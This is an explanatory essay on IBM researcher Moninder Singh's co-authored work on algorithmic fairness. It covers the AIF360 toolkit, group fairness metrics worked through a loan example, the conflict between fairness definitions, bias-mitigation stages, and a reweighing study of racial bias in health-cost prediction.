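# Moninder Singh's views on putting fairness and trustworthy AI into practice in industry

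## Who is Moninder Singh, and where are his views on fairness recorded?

Moninder Singh is a computer scientist at IBM's Thomas J. Watson Research Center in Yorktown Heights, New York. He belongs to the team that built AI Fairness 360 (AIF360), an open-source Python toolkit for measuring and reducing bias in machine-learning models. The team, spread across IBM's laboratories in the United States and India, built it as a summer project in 2018, according to IBM Research's announcement post, *Introducing AI Fairness 360*.

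The toolkit belongs to the field of algorithmic fairness. Banks, employers and courts use machine-learning models to help decide who gets a mortgage, a job or a prison term. These models learn from records of past cases. If prejudice shaped those records, or if they contain too many people from one group and too few from another, the model tends to repeat the pattern. IBM Research acknowledges in the launch post that any model that sorts people discriminates in the statistical sense. This becomes objectionable when it systematically puts some groups at an advantage and others at a disadvantage. Researchers in the field look for ways to measure and correct such bias, and much of Singh's work on fairness concerns how people in industry can use those methods.

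### From Bayesian networks to language models

Singh was publishing research long before he worked on fairness. His entry in dblp, a widely used bibliography of computer science, begins in 1993, twenty-five years before AIF360, with a paper he wrote with Marco Valtorta on building Bayesian networks from data. A Bayesian network is a diagram in which arrows show which variables depend directly on others, with probabilities attached. For instance, a doctor can use a network of diseases and symptoms to work out how likely a disease is, given some of the symptoms. Singh and Valtorta wanted an algorithm that could find the arrows from a table of observations, so that no expert had to draw them. Singh worked on these networks until 1997, including how to learn them from incomplete data and how to choose which variables to keep. One paper from those years applied them to risk management in telecommunications.

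His later work was more varied and much closer to business. In 2002 he co-wrote a paper on commonsense reasoning in the *IBM Systems Journal* with John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky, two of the founders of AI, among others. His other papers from that decade deal with cleaning up companies' purchasing records and planning staffing for service contracts. From 2011 on he published several papers about employees, covering how productive salespeople are, who is likely to quit, and whom the company might retrain for another job. In 2017 he and eight co-authors described a system for predicting healthcare costs.

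None of those papers has fairness in its title, but models that rank employees by their likelihood of leaving, or patients by their expected cost, can treat groups unequally. His later turn to fairness is therefore less abrupt than the titles suggest. IBM Research made a similar point about the health work in the launch post, saying that people on the team had served health insurers for years "without explicit fairness considerations".

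After 2018 fairness became one of his main subjects. He also worked on AI Explainability 360, a companion toolkit for explaining models' outputs, and from 2021 he turned increasingly to language models. With Ioana Baldini and others he studied how fairly these models classify toxic text, and he co-wrote SocialStigmaQA (2024), a set of questions that tests whether text-generating models amplify social stigma. By July 2024 dblp listed 47 conference and workshop papers and 13 journal articles under his name. His later work is in the ACL Anthology, an archive of research on language processing. His page there, *Moninder Singh*, includes a 2025 paper on whether language models apply a rule about "all surgeons" to cardiac surgeons too. The most recent entry, *AI Steerability 360* (2026), by Erik Miehling, Singh and eleven others, describes an open-source toolkit for steering large language models.

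### How far the papers show his own opinion

Singh has rarely written alone, so his own views on fairness are harder to establish than the facts of his career. The last paper that dblp lists under his name alone dates from 1997. He does not appear to have given an interview or recorded talk on fairness, or to have published his own essay about it, so the record consists of joint papers.

The best known of them, Bellamy, Dey and colleagues' *AI Fairness 360* (2018), is also the least informative about Singh personally. The paper, which introduced the toolkit, lists its eighteen authors alphabetically, so Singh's place as sixteenth doesn't indicate what he argued for. Because he put his name to it, it seems reasonable to treat its positions as ones he shared in 2018, but any particular sentence could have come from any of the eighteen. The same caution applies to Bellamy, Dey and colleagues'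 *Think Your Artificial Intelligence Software Is Fair?* (2019), an article for software engineers with seventeen authors, also listed alphabetically.

Two papers with fewer authors are better evidence of Singh's own views. *Understanding racial bias in health using the Medical Expenditure Panel Survey data* (Singh and Ramamurthy, 2019) examines what happens to Black patients when a model uses healthcare spending as a stand-in for health. *An Empirical Study of Accuracy, Fairness, Explainability, Distributional Robustness, and Adversarial Robustness* (Singh, Varshney and colleagues, 2021) compares several types of model on those criteria. Singh is first author of both, and neither list is alphabetical. In computer science, the first author is usually the person who led the work, though this is only a convention and a co-author may well have written any given passage. Still, a two-person paper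 with Singh listed first is much better evidence of his opinion than a paper by eighteen people, and deserves more weight where the two differ in emphasis.

Singh, Yunfeng Zhang, Rachel Bellamy and Q. Vera Liao also prepared *Introduction to AI Fairness* (2020), a beginners' course for CHI, a large conference on human-computer interaction. They offered it again in 2021. According to the published abstract, the course covers the many definitions of fairness, the measurements that go with them and the ways to reduce bias, without a stated preference for any of them.

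He also co-wrote one UNDP blog post, *Artificial intelligence and the future of our work* (2018), with Serge Kapto and Devika Iyer of the United Nations Development Programme. Most of it describes a system that compares a country's development plan with the 169 targets of the UN's Sustainable Development Goals. Experts take three to four weeks to make this comparison, and the three expected the system to cut that to three or four days. Near the end they write that AI "is not good or bad in and of itself" and that its benefits should reach the most marginalized people in particular, a general view that many people in the field would agree with. The post came out in January 2018, some months before AIF360, and does not discuss how to measure fairness.

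Nearly every position in the fairness papers should be attributed to Singh and his co-authors together. Remarks by individual colleagues can't fill the gaps in the record of his own views. Kush Varshney has written with Singh since 2011 and co-wrote most of the major fairness papers, but what he said on his own is evidence only of his own views. The "I" in IBM's launch post could be anyone on a team of nineteen. The fairness papers date mostly from 2018 to 2024, and Singh may have changed some of his views since.

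### The basic terms, with a loan example

The papers share a few terms, which an invented example can introduce. Suppose a bank uses a model to decide on 200 loan applications, 100 from group P, which banks have historically treated better, and 100 from group U. Because the example is invented, the table can also show which applicants would repay their loans, which a real bank would not fully know.

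| | Group P | Group U |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Would repay | 60 | 40 |
| Would repay, and the model approves them | 48 | 30 |
| Would default | 40 | 60 |
| Would default, and the model approves them | 12 | 6 |
| All approvals | 60 | 36 |

A *protected attribute* divides people into groups whose outcomes ought to be comparable, here the *privileged group* P and the *unprivileged group* U. Bellamy and colleagues give race, gender, caste and religion as examples, and add that the choice depends on the application. In the 2021 study, for example, Singh and his co-authors used race for American mortgage data, sex for German credit data and age for heart disease data.

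A *favorable label* is an outcome that benefits the person who receives it, such as being approved, being hired or not being arrested. Which outcome is favorable is not always obvious. In the health-spending study, a prediction of high costs is good for the patient, because care programs use such predictions to decide whom to help.

The *base rate* is the share of a group that truly has the outcome in question, which here is repayment. It is 60% for P and 40% for U.

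*Group fairness* is the aim of giving similar treatment or outcomes to groups defined by a protected attribute. Four measures of it recur in the papers. In the formulas below, $\hat{Y}=1$ means the model approves the applicant, and $D$ is the applicant's group.

The *disparate impact ratio* divides one approval rate by the other:

$$\frac{\Pr(\hat{Y}=1 \mid D=\text{unprivileged})}{\Pr(\hat{Y}=1 \mid D=\text{privileged})} = \frac{0.36}{0.60} = 0.60$$

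A value of 1 means parity. In the example, an applicant from group U is 60% as likely to get a loan as one from group P.

The *statistical parity difference* compares the same two rates by subtraction, so that parity is 0:

$$\Pr(\hat{Y}=1 \mid D=\text{unprivileged}) - \Pr(\hat{Y}=1 \mid D=\text{privileged}) = 0.36 - 0.60 = -0.24$$

A negative difference means that the unprivileged group does worse. The ratio and the difference always show the same group behind, but they can make the gap look very different in size. If the bank approved 2% of the privileged group and 1% of the unprivileged group, the ratio would be 0.5, which suggests a large gap, and the difference would be −0.01, which suggests a small one.

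Both measures also work on the training data before a model is built, using the recorded outcomes in place of the model's decisions. If the table's repayment figures were the bank's historical records, the ratio in the data would be 0.40/0.60, or about 0.67, and the difference would be −0.20. The model would therefore have widened a gap already in the data.

The other two measures take into account who deserved the loan. The *true positive rate* (TPR) is the share of people who would repay whom the model approves, and the *false positive rate* (FPR) is the share of people who would default whom the model approves anyway. The *equal opportunity difference* uses only the first:

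$$\text{TPR}_{\text{unprivileged}} - \text{TPR}_{\text{privileged}} = \frac{30}{40} - \frac{48}{60} = 0.75 - 0.80 = -0.05$$

By this measure the same model looks nearly fair. An applicant who would repay has almost the same chance of approval in either group.

The *average odds difference* brings in the false positives as well, by taking the mean of the two gaps:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[(\text{FPR}_{\text{unprivileged}} - \text{FPR}_{\text{privileged}}) + (\text{TPR}_{\text{unprivileged}} - \text{TPR}_{\text{privileged}})\big]$$

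The false positive rates are 6/60, or 0.10, for U and 12/40, or 0.30, for P. The difference is −0.20, and averaging it with −0.05 gives −0.125. So on this measure, most of the model's unfairness lies in its leniency toward people in group P who will not repay.

A weakness of averaging is that gaps in opposite directions cancel. If the model had approved 21 of the 60 would-be defaulters in group U, the false positive gap would have been +0.05 and the average 0, even though neither rate would have been equal across the groups. A stricter standard, *equalized odds*, requires each gap to be zero.

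The four numbers differ so much here largely because the base rates differ. A perfect model, which approves everyone who would repay and nobody else, would have an equal opportunity difference and an average odds difference of 0, but its disparate impact ratio would still be only 0.67. Whether that model is fair depends on what one thinks about the gap in repayment itself, which no formula can settle. The first two measures require only the decisions and the groups, but the last two require the true outcomes, and a lender never finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid.

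*Individual fairness* is a separate aim, which is that similar individuals should receive similar treatment or outcomes. A model can satisfy a group measure and still fail badly on individual fairness. For example, the bank could raise group U's approvals to 60 by approving 24 of the 64 people it had refused, chosen by lot. The disparate impact ratio would then be a perfect 1, but two applicants from group U with identical finances might get opposite answers. To measure individual fairness, someone first has to decide what makes two people similar. Singh and his co-authors note in the 2021 study that the comparison typically leaves out protected attributes, but someone still has to decide which other attributes should count.

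A team that finds a gap it wants to close can step in at three points, and Bellamy and colleagues sort the methods for reducing bias accordingly:

- Pre-processing changes the training data before the model learns from it.
- In-processing changes the way the model learns.
- Post-processing changes the model's predictions after it has made them.

A team's choice among these depends on what it can access. A bank that buys its model from a vendor, and can neither retrain it nor see the data it was trained on, can use only post-processing.

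## How should a team choose fairness metrics and weigh fairness against other goals?

Singh and his co-authors do not recommend any one metric. In the AIF360 paper, Bellamy and colleagues explain that the toolkit needs many metrics because "there is no one best metric relevant for all contexts". They write that a team should choose based on its knowledge of the subject and its "worldview". A lender, for example, knows how a wrongly refused mortgage harms the applicant. "Worldview" is a technical term they took from an earlier paper.

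### Two worldviews

*On the (im)possibility of fairness* (Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian, 2016) starts from the gap between what a decision-maker wants to know and what it can measure. A college may want to admit students with potential and grit, but it has only test scores, grades and survey answers. Nobody can observe potential directly, so any claim that the admissions process is fair depends on an assumption about how well the measurements reflect potential.

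One possible assumption is "what you see is what you get", meaning that the measurements are accurate apart from small errors, so the college can use test scores and grades to compare applicants correctly. The other is "we're all equal", meaning that all groups have nearly the same spread of ability, so if their scores differ, the scores are flawed. Friedler and colleagues cite research suggesting that verbal questions on the SAT, an American college entrance exam, work differently for African-American test takers. They also allow a second reading of "we're all equal", with the same mathematics, in which the groups may really differ by the time they apply, perhaps because some went to worse schools, but the college should decide as if they did not.

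Data alone usually can't show which worldview is right. Yeom and Tschantz (2018), in *Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews*, give the example of predicting who will reoffend. If police are more likely to arrest members of one group for the same crime, that group's recorded reoffending rate will be higher even if the true rates are equal. The true rates are typically impossible to measure, so the team has to make an assumption about them.

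IBM's published guidance links each worldview to particular metrics. In *AI Fairness*, a short book for practitioners, Mahoney, Varshney and Hind (2020) recommend the disparate impact ratio or the statistical parity difference to teams that hold "we're all equal". For "what you see is what you get", they recommend metrics based on equalized odds, such as the average odds difference. (Singh is not an author, though Varshney and Hind built AIF360 with him.) If a team trusts the recorded outcomes, it can sensibly use them to count a model's errors. If it doesn't, those error counts will contain the same distortion as the records, so it is safer to compare approval rates between groups.

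In their paper, however, Friedler and colleagues pair "what you see is what you get" with individual fairness, not equalized odds, and argue that under this worldview equalizing outcomes between groups is unfair. They add that a team with the wrong assumption treats the better-qualified group unfairly if it equalizes outcomes when the groups really differ, and the other group unfairly if it trusts data that exaggerate the difference.

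### A conflict in numbers

Suppose 100 people from each of two groups apply for loans. According to the bank's records, 50 applicants in group A, the privileged group, and 20 in group B are qualified. A perfect classifier, which approves exactly those 70 people, satisfies equalized odds, but its disparate impact ratio is 0.20/0.50, or 0.4. The minimum under the "four-fifths rule", an American guideline on hiring, is 0.8.

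Now suppose the bank still makes 70 loans but wants equal approval rates, so it approves 35 people in each group. Even if it can identify every qualified applicant, it has to refuse 15 of them in group A and approve 15 unqualified applicants in group B. The table shows these two policies and two compromises between them.

| Approved in A / in B | Disparate impact ratio | True positive rate, A / B | False positive rate, A / B | Correct decisions |
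|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 / 20 | 0.40 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0 / 0 | 100% |
| 45 / 25 | 0.56 | 0.90 / 1.00 | 0 / 0.06 | 95% |
| 40 / 30 | 0.75 | 0.80 / 1.00 | 0 / 0.13 | 90% |
| 35 / 35 | 1.00 | 0.70 / 1.00 | 0 / 0.19 | 85% |

Could a cleverer model achieve both parity and equalized odds? Only by ignoring who is qualified. Under equalized odds the TPR and FPR are the same for both groups, so their approval rates are

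$$A:\ 0.5\,\text{TPR} + 0.5\,\text{FPR} \qquad B:\ 0.2\,\text{TPR} + 0.8\,\text{FPR}$$

These are equal only when TPR equals FPR, so a qualified applicant is no more likely to be approved than an unqualified one. Approving 35% of applicants at random would pass both tests but would be useless to a bank.

Which row looks fair depends on the worldview. To someone who trusts the records, the last row shows a bank turning away 15 people who deserved a loan. Someone who believes the groups are equally creditworthy might think the records are wrong and the true figure is about 35 in each group. For that person, the "perfect" classifier in the first row repeats the records' mistakes, and the error rates in the table are unreliable.

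### What the impossibility theorem proves

Bellamy and colleagues write that researchers have shown it is impossible to satisfy all definitions of fairness at once. The theorem they cite is narrower. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, studied scores that estimate the probability that a person belongs to the "positive class", such as people who will be arrested again. They considered three conditions:

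- Calibration within groups: in each group, of the people with a score of 0.3, 30% really are in the positive class, and likewise for every other score.
- Balance for the positive class: people in the positive class have the same average score in both groups.
- Balance for the negative class: the same is true of everyone else.

They proved that scores can meet all three conditions only if prediction is perfect or the two groups have the same base rate. The numbers from the loan example show why. Let $x$ be the average score of qualified applicants and $y$ the average score of unqualified ones. The two balance conditions make $x$ and $y$ the same in both groups. Calibration means that the scores in each group must add up to its number of qualified people:

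$$50x + 50y = 50 \qquad 20x + 80y = 20$$

The first equation gives $y = 1 - x$ and the second gives $y = (1 - x)/4$. Both can hold only if $x = 1$ and $y = 0$, which is perfect prediction. If each group had 50 qualified people, the two equations would be identical, and imperfect predictions could satisfy both. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that scores can nearly meet all three conditions only if prediction is nearly perfect or base rates are nearly equal. The result applies equally to a human who estimates risk.

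Kleinberg and colleagues treat statistical parity as separate from their three conditions, and as often neither feasible nor desirable when the task is to assess risk. The conflict in the loan table is therefore not an instance of their theorem. The perfect classifier there meets all three conditions but still has a disparate impact ratio of 0.4. A team can also meet some of the conditions and give up another without contradicting the theorem.

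The theorem grew out of a dispute over COMPAS, a risk tool that American courts used in bail decisions. Raghavan (2024) recounts the dispute in *What Should We Do when Our Ideas of Fairness Conflict*. In 2016, journalists at ProPublica found that among defendants who were not arrested again, Black defendants had received higher scores than white ones. The tool's developer, Northpointe, replied that a given score predicted reoffending about equally well for both races. No set of scores could have satisfied both sides, because the two groups had different base rates in the data and the predictions were far from perfect.

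Raghavan, who co-wrote the theorem, argues that toolkits, including IBM's, can't supply even a minimum standard for algorithms in every setting, because nearly every algorithm will fail at least one reasonable test. Raghavan describes a partial way out, in which an algorithm produces calibrated scores and a human applies a threshold to them, so that the final decisions have equal error rates. This works only if the human sticks to the threshold, but it suggests that a team should ask at which stage it needs each property.

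### Does a menu of 71 metrics help?

Bellamy and colleagues defend the toolkit's size by arguing that a short list might leave out the metric a user needs. This seems right, but their experience with the toolkit's web demo suggests that most people have more trouble choosing a metric than finding enough of them to choose from.

In early mock-ups of the demo, users picked a dataset, one or two protected attributes and one of up to five metrics. The designers found that this overwhelmed even people familiar with AI, because it "required choices they were not yet equipped to make". So they reduced the first step to a choice among three datasets, and the demo then showed all five metrics for two protected attributes. They also learned to color the range of values that counts as fair. Bellamy and colleagues don't report how many people tried the mock-ups, so this evidence is anecdotal, but it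 still carries some weight because the designers had good reason to want the menu to work. Showing all five metrics only postpones the choice, because users still have to decide what to do when the metrics give conflicting results.

How often metrics disagree depends on which ones a team compares. Bellamy and colleagues observed that the four they tested seemed to be correlated. In *Fair Enough* (2021), Majumder, Chakraborty and colleagues applied 30 metrics from AIF360 to seven datasets. They counted a difference as fair if it was within 0.1 of zero, and a ratio as fair if it was between 0.8 and 1.2. Of the 26 metrics that measure the fairness of a model's predictions, 23% showed unfairness in the data on student grades and 77% in the data on Titanic survival. Every dataset produced some disagreement among the metrics. When the researchers used reweighing to reduce bias in census data on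 income, 13 metrics moved toward their ideal value and 13 moved away.

Many of the 26 metrics were close to duplicates, though, and Majumder and colleagues sorted them into seven clusters. They advise a team to decide what kind of fairness it wants, find the clusters that match, and test one metric from each. This is a sensible way to shorten the list, but metrics in the same cluster can give different results. The student data failed on the disparate impact ratio but passed on the statistical parity difference, which is in the same cluster. Mahoney and colleagues say that ratio and difference versions convey essentially the same information, so a team can use whichever its members find more comfortable. That advice becomes risky once the team sets a pass mark. The survey *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) also warns that this seemingly harmless choice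 can matter.

The rest of IBM's guidance better answers the complaint that the toolkit leaves users with the hard part. Mahoney and colleagues recommend choosing several metrics with subject experts and the main stakeholders, and reaching some agreement on goals before anyone builds a model. They restrict the toolkit to "a very limited setting", namely allocation or risk assessment problems with well-defined protected attributes. They also say its tools address only "a narrow sliver of overall fairness issues". A team that follows this advice and knows its worldview can narrow the 77 metrics that AIF360 had by 2020 to a handful.

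But the guidance does not explain how to choose a worldview, which is most of the difficulty. Keydana (2021), in *Starting to think about AI Fairness*, an introduction that draws on IBM's guidance page, calls the choice of metric a technical decision "only to a small degree". Keydana advises asking whether each column in the data measures what the team cares about. For example, a company might train a hiring model on whether past employees passed probation. If managers judged some groups more harshly, the model will learn that bias, and a metric calculated with the probation results as ground truth will not reveal it.

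Recent studies suggest that many teams never have this discussion. For *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle* (2025), Boufaied, Nguyen and De Souza Santos interviewed 26 practitioners, and only one described using metrics to work out what fairness required of a system. Others complained that they lacked a clear definition or clear metrics. According to *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments* (2026), teams often follow legal requirements or their organization's habits, and they commonly use one metric for every protected attribute.

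Involving stakeholders may also change which metric a team chooses. In *I think this is fair* (2025), stakeholders chose among eight metrics or defined their own. Popular choices included measures of individual fairness, such as whether a decision would stay the same if the person belonged to a different group. AI experts often choose statistical parity instead, which is easier to implement and common in legal settings. This supports IBM's advice to consult stakeholders, but teams that do will probably hear requests that are harder to turn into code.

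### Weighing fairness against accuracy, explanation and robustness

Teams want other things from a model besides fairness, and Singh and colleagues measured several of them alongside it in their 2021 study. They trained four types of model on eight datasets: gradient boosting and random forests, which both combine many decision trees; logistic regression, which adds up weighted features; and the multilayer perceptron, a simple neural network. They used five-fold cross-validation, splitting the data into five parts and testing on each part in turn after training on the other four.

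For fairness they used the disparate impact ratio. They judged explanations by whether the features that an explanation tool called LIME picked out as important really affected the model's confidence. For adversarial robustness, they measured how much an attacker would have to alter a person's data to change the decision. No model type did best on everything:

| Model type | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | Explanations | Adversarial robustness |
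|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient boosting | Typically best | Often among the worst | Often poor | Among the best |
| Random forest | Good on most datasets | Good on most datasets | Usually second best | Among the best |
| Logistic regression | Often relatively poor | Often good | Usually best | Relatively poor |
| Multilayer perceptron | Usually poor | Better, mainly on large datasets | Usually worst | Often worst |

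Fairness varied too much from one dataset to another to fit in such a table. The contrast was sharpest for American mortgage applications, where the disparate impact ratio was 0.25 for logistic regression and 0.95 for gradient boosting. Lenders had actually approved 85.7% of Black applicants and 94.1% of white ones, a ratio of 0.91. Logistic regression therefore greatly widened a modest gap, and Singh and colleagues do not explain why. On a Portuguese bank's marketing data, two models were biased against younger people and the other two against older people. On two other datasets, all four models were about equally unfair. A team that tries only one type of model can't tell whether the choice of model affects fairness on its data.

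Singh and colleagues also tested the models under distribution shift, on people unlike those in the training data. For instance, they held back eleven Northeastern states from the mortgage data and Uganda from a dataset on bank accounts in East Africa. Fairness got much worse, and accuracy fell by 10–15% for some models and datasets. A good fairness result before launch is therefore weak evidence that a model will be fair to a different population.

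But the size of this effect is hard to interpret because the study used only one fairness metric. In its census data, 13.9% of non-white and 26.9% of white people born in the United States had high incomes, compared with 23% and 17.4% of those born elsewhere. Even a perfect model's disparate impact ratio would have risen from 0.52 to 1.32 because the population had changed. Equalized odds would have helped separate such changes from a model's own errors. Singh and colleagues acknowledged that this metric may suit some applications better, and planned to report other metrics in later work.

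There is also a problem with balanced accuracy. The standard formula averages the true positive rate and the true negative rate, but the one printed in the paper is

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{TP}{TP+FP} + \frac{TN}{TN+FN}\right)$$

where $TP$ and $FP$ are the numbers of true and false positives, and $TN$ and $FN$ the numbers of true and false negatives. This averages how often the model is right when it predicts "yes" and how often it is right when it predicts "no", and the result can be very different. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 patients will have high costs, and a cautious model flags 20 patients and is right about 18. The standard formula gives 0.59 and the printed one gives 0.91. The mistake may be only in the printing. Gradient boosting scored well on accuracy and badly on balanced accuracy, which is what one would expect of a cautious model under the standard formula. But the paper does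 not settle the question, so its balanced-accuracy results deserve less weight than the others.

Even a study with these limits can help a team rule out options. If one model is less fair and less accurate than another, and no better in any other way, the team can drop it. The remaining models form what economists call a Pareto frontier, where improving on one goal means giving up something on another. *Fairness vs Performance* (2026) applies this idea to decision systems and covers notions of fairness other than equality, such as judging a system by how well the worst-off group does.

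The four policies in the loan table lie on such a frontier. A model with a ratio of 0.56 and 88% correct decisions would not lie on it, because the second policy has the same ratio and gets 95% right. The frontier shows the trade-off at each step, but not which policy the bank should choose. Going from a ratio of 0.75 to full parity means refusing five more qualified people in group A and lending to five more people in group B who, according to the records, are not qualified.

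## Where in the machine-learning pipeline should bias be corrected?

Bellamy and colleagues base the choice of where to correct bias on what developers can access. Pre-processing requires control of the training data, in-processing requires control of the learning procedure, and post-processing needs only a finished model. Mahoney and colleagues give the same advice in IBM's 2020 guide.

Practical constraints also limit where bias can be corrected. Reweighing normally needs a learning procedure that accepts weights. Most post-processing methods need a model that outputs probabilities, according to *BiMi Sheets* (2025), so a bank cannot use them if its vendor supplies only "approve" or "refuse". Nagireddy, Ju, Singh and colleagues point out in *Function Composition in Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) that some policies or regulations may forbid any change to the training data.

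A team can use the access rule to determine which methods are available to it, but not which is best if it can use them all. Bellamy and colleagues ran an experiment relevant to that choice.

### The 2018 test of nine algorithms

The first version of AIF360 had nine bias mitigation algorithms:

| Stage | Algorithm | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-processing | Reweighing | Weights each training example according to its group and label |
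| Pre-processing | Optimized pre-processing | Edits features and labels, with limits on how far any record may change |
| Pre-processing | Learning fair representations | Re-encodes the data so as to hide the protected attribute |
| Pre-processing | Disparate impact remover | Edits feature values but keeps the ranking within each group |
| In-processing | Adversarial debiasing | Trains the model against a second one that tries to guess the group from the predictions |
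| In-processing | Prejudice remover | Adds a penalty for discrimination to the training objective |
| Post-processing | Equalized odds post-processing | Changes some outputs at random, with probabilities that bring error rates closer together |
| Post-processing | Calibrated equalized odds | Does much the same, starting from calibrated scores |
| Post-processing | Reject option classification | Favors the unprivileged group where the model is least certain |

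Bellamy and colleagues tested the corrections on American census records about income (45,222 people), German credit records (1,000) and the COMPAS data on reoffending (6,167). They trained models with and without each correction and calculated the four fairness metrics defined earlier. They repeated this on 25 random splits of each dataset to see how much the results depended on chance. Each split used half the data for training, 20% for setting the approval threshold and 30% for testing.

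Reweighing and optimized pre-processing made the models fairer with little loss of accuracy. Reject option classification also made them much fairer but significantly less accurate. The two equalized odds methods had little effect. Bellamy and colleagues concluded that reweighing and optimized pre-processing are good options for a team that can modify its data. For a team with only a black-box model, they called reject option classification a decent choice on average, "although it is brittle".

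Fairness varied much more than accuracy from one data split to another, especially in the German dataset, the smallest of the three. A team with a thousand records could easily mistake the effect of a lucky split for a successful bias correction.

Reject option classification might be brittle because of how it works. For example, a bank might treat applicants with a 40–60% estimated chance of repaying as uncertain, then approve everyone in that band from the unprivileged group and refuse everyone in it from the privileged group. The effect depends on how many people fall in the band, which differs between models and datasets. The method also treats two applicants with identical scores differently because of their group, so it can do badly on individual fairness.

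Later results show how much the effect can vary. *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared eight conventional corrections with eight based on language models, and the conventional ones did better on average. The table shows its results for reject option classification with sex as the protected attribute, averaged over four types of model. The two fairness metrics are absolute values, so 0 is ideal.

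| Dataset | Statistical parity difference | Equal opportunity difference | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census income | 0.181 → 0.036 | 0.096 → 0.157 | 84.9% → 77.6% |
| COMPAS | 0.284 → 0.057 | 0.221 → 0.042 | 64.6% → 64.7% |
| Credit card default | 0.021 → 0.027 | 0.011 → 0.018 | 81.3% → 78.7% |

On the COMPAS data, the correction improved both metrics without reducing accuracy. On the census data, it nearly closed the gap in favorable predictions, but it widened the gap in true positive rates and lowered accuracy by seven points. The credit models were already almost fair, and the correction made them slightly worse.

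Other researchers favor the two stages that did less well in 2018. According to *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, in-processing typically gives the best trade-off because it optimizes for accuracy and fairness at the same time. *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* (2023) argues for post-processing, based on more than 11,000 trained models. In every case, post-processing the most accurate model could achieve any of the best available trade-offs between accuracy and equal error rates.

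These conclusions conflict less than they seem to, because the goals differ. The 2023 result is about error rates, so it matters most to a team that trusts its records and wants equalized odds. Reweighing is meant to remove the gap in recorded outcomes, which makes sense under "we're all equal" but much less if the team thinks the gap is real. So a team should choose a worldview before choosing a stage.

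### How reweighing works

Reweighing gives every combination of group and label its own weight:

$$w(\text{group}, \text{label}) = \frac{P(\text{group})\,P(\text{label})}{P(\text{group}, \text{label})}$$

The numerator is how common the combination would be if group and label were independent, and the denominator is how common it actually is. Dividing both by $P(\text{group})$ simplifies the weight to the label's overall rate divided by the label's rate within that group.

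The health survey in Singh and colleagues' 2021 study makes a good example. In its training data, 64.1% of patients were White and the rest were Black. High spending was the favorable label, and 10.27% of White patients and 6.79% of Black patients had it, or about 9% overall. The weight for a high spender is therefore 9.02/10.27, or about 0.88, if the patient is White and 9.02/6.79, or about 1.33, if the patient is Black. (The paper prints only the rates. The weights are our calculation.) For every 1,000 patients, this gives:

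| | Patients | Weight | Weighted count |
|---|---|---|---|
| White, high spending | 66 | 0.878 | 58 |
| White, other | 575 | 1.014 | 583 |
| Black, high spending | 24 | 1.328 | 32 |
| Black, other | 335 | 0.976 | 327 |

In the weighted data, 9% of each group are high spenders. The method leaves every record unchanged and adjusts only how much each one counts during training, so missing a Black high spender now counts about 1.5 times as much as missing a White one.

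Oldfield, Xu and Kandanaarachchi (2025), in *Revisiting Pre-processing Group Fairness*, tested four pre-processing methods with a benchmark built on AIF360. Reweighing achieved a perfect disparate impact ratio of 1 on all three datasets they report, but its formula guarantees this result in the weighted data, so it is not evidence that the method works. They also tested a model trained on the reweighted census data, which is more informative. Its predictions were fairer across most approval thresholds, and its balanced accuracy was about the same as before. The 2021 study also found that reweighing substantially reduced bias in models' predictions, although random forests benefited less than other models.

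Pre-processing can even damage the data while giving it a good fairness score. In Oldfield and colleagues' benchmark, learning fair representations gave all 1,000 German applicants a good credit rating, which is perfectly equal but of no use to a lender. Optimized pre-processing did much better, raising the ratio in the census data from 0.36 to 0.82 while keeping the share of high earners realistic.

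Oldfield and colleagues also concluded that the disparate impact remover does little on its own, because it left the ratio in the data unchanged. This conclusion seems unfair, because the method edits features, not labels, and so cannot change a ratio calculated from the labels. Bellamy and colleagues had left it out of their own before-and-after comparison of the data for this reason. Testing whether the method helps requires training a model on the edited features.

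### Reweighing in the health-spending study

In their 2019 paper, Singh and Ramamurthy applied reweighing to the kind of cost prediction that care programs use to choose patients. They trained a logistic regression model on people surveyed in 2014–2015, then used it to pick the 10% of people in the 2015–2016 survey group who seemed most likely to have high costs in their second year.

The researchers left out income, employment and previous spending, although all three predict future costs well. One reason was that a care program can do something about a chronic disease but not about past spending. As a result, even before any bias correction, the people the model selected had about five chronic conditions on average, compared with three and a half to four among those who were actually in the top tenth for spending. But the model still selected 10.7% of White patients and only 6.8% of Black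 patients.

After reweighing, it selected 9.9% of White patients and 11% of Black patients. The disparate impact ratio had gone from about 0.64 to 1.11. Balanced accuracy fell from just under 73% to just over 71%. The health gaps between the selected patients mostly narrowed:

| Average among selected patients | White, before | Black, before | White, after | Black, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronic conditions | 4.89 | 5.18 | 4.96 | 4.84 |
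| Physical health (1 excellent, 5 poor) | 3.55 | 3.90 | 3.58 | 3.62 |
| Mental health (1 excellent, 5 poor) | 2.53 | 2.99 | 2.57 | 2.76 |
| Emergency room visits | 0.45 | 0.65 | 0.48 | 0.53 |
| Nights in hospital | 1.32 | 2.58 | 1.41 | 2.33 |

Singh and Ramamurthy write that before the correction, Black patients had to be sicker than White patients to be selected. Afterwards the two groups were close on most measures, and White patients had slightly more chronic conditions. But selected Black patients still spent far more nights in hospital and reported worse mental health.

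Part of the narrowing is expected when a program admits more people from one group, since the additional patients tend to be less sick than those already enrolled. The averages also don't show how sick a person near the cut-off had to be, which would be a better test of equal treatment. The paper gives a single result for each measure, with no estimate of how much it might vary by chance.

The loss of balanced accuracy may matter less than it seems, because it measures how well the model predicts spending. A model that passed over some healthy but expensive patients for sicker, lower-cost ones would score worse, even though care programs are meant to help the sicker patients. The study doesn't report how well either version identified the patients who most needed help.

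### Is spending the right thing to predict?

After reweighing, the model still predicts spending, which is a poor measure of need. In the study, even after the correction, selected Black patients spent an average of 2.33 nights in hospital and cost $16,200, while selected White patients spent 1.41 nights and cost $18,400. Singh and Ramamurthy also cite Obermeyer and Mullainathan, who studied an algorithm that guided care for more than 70 million Americans and found that, at the highest risk levels, Black patients had significantly more chronic illnesses than White patients with the same score.

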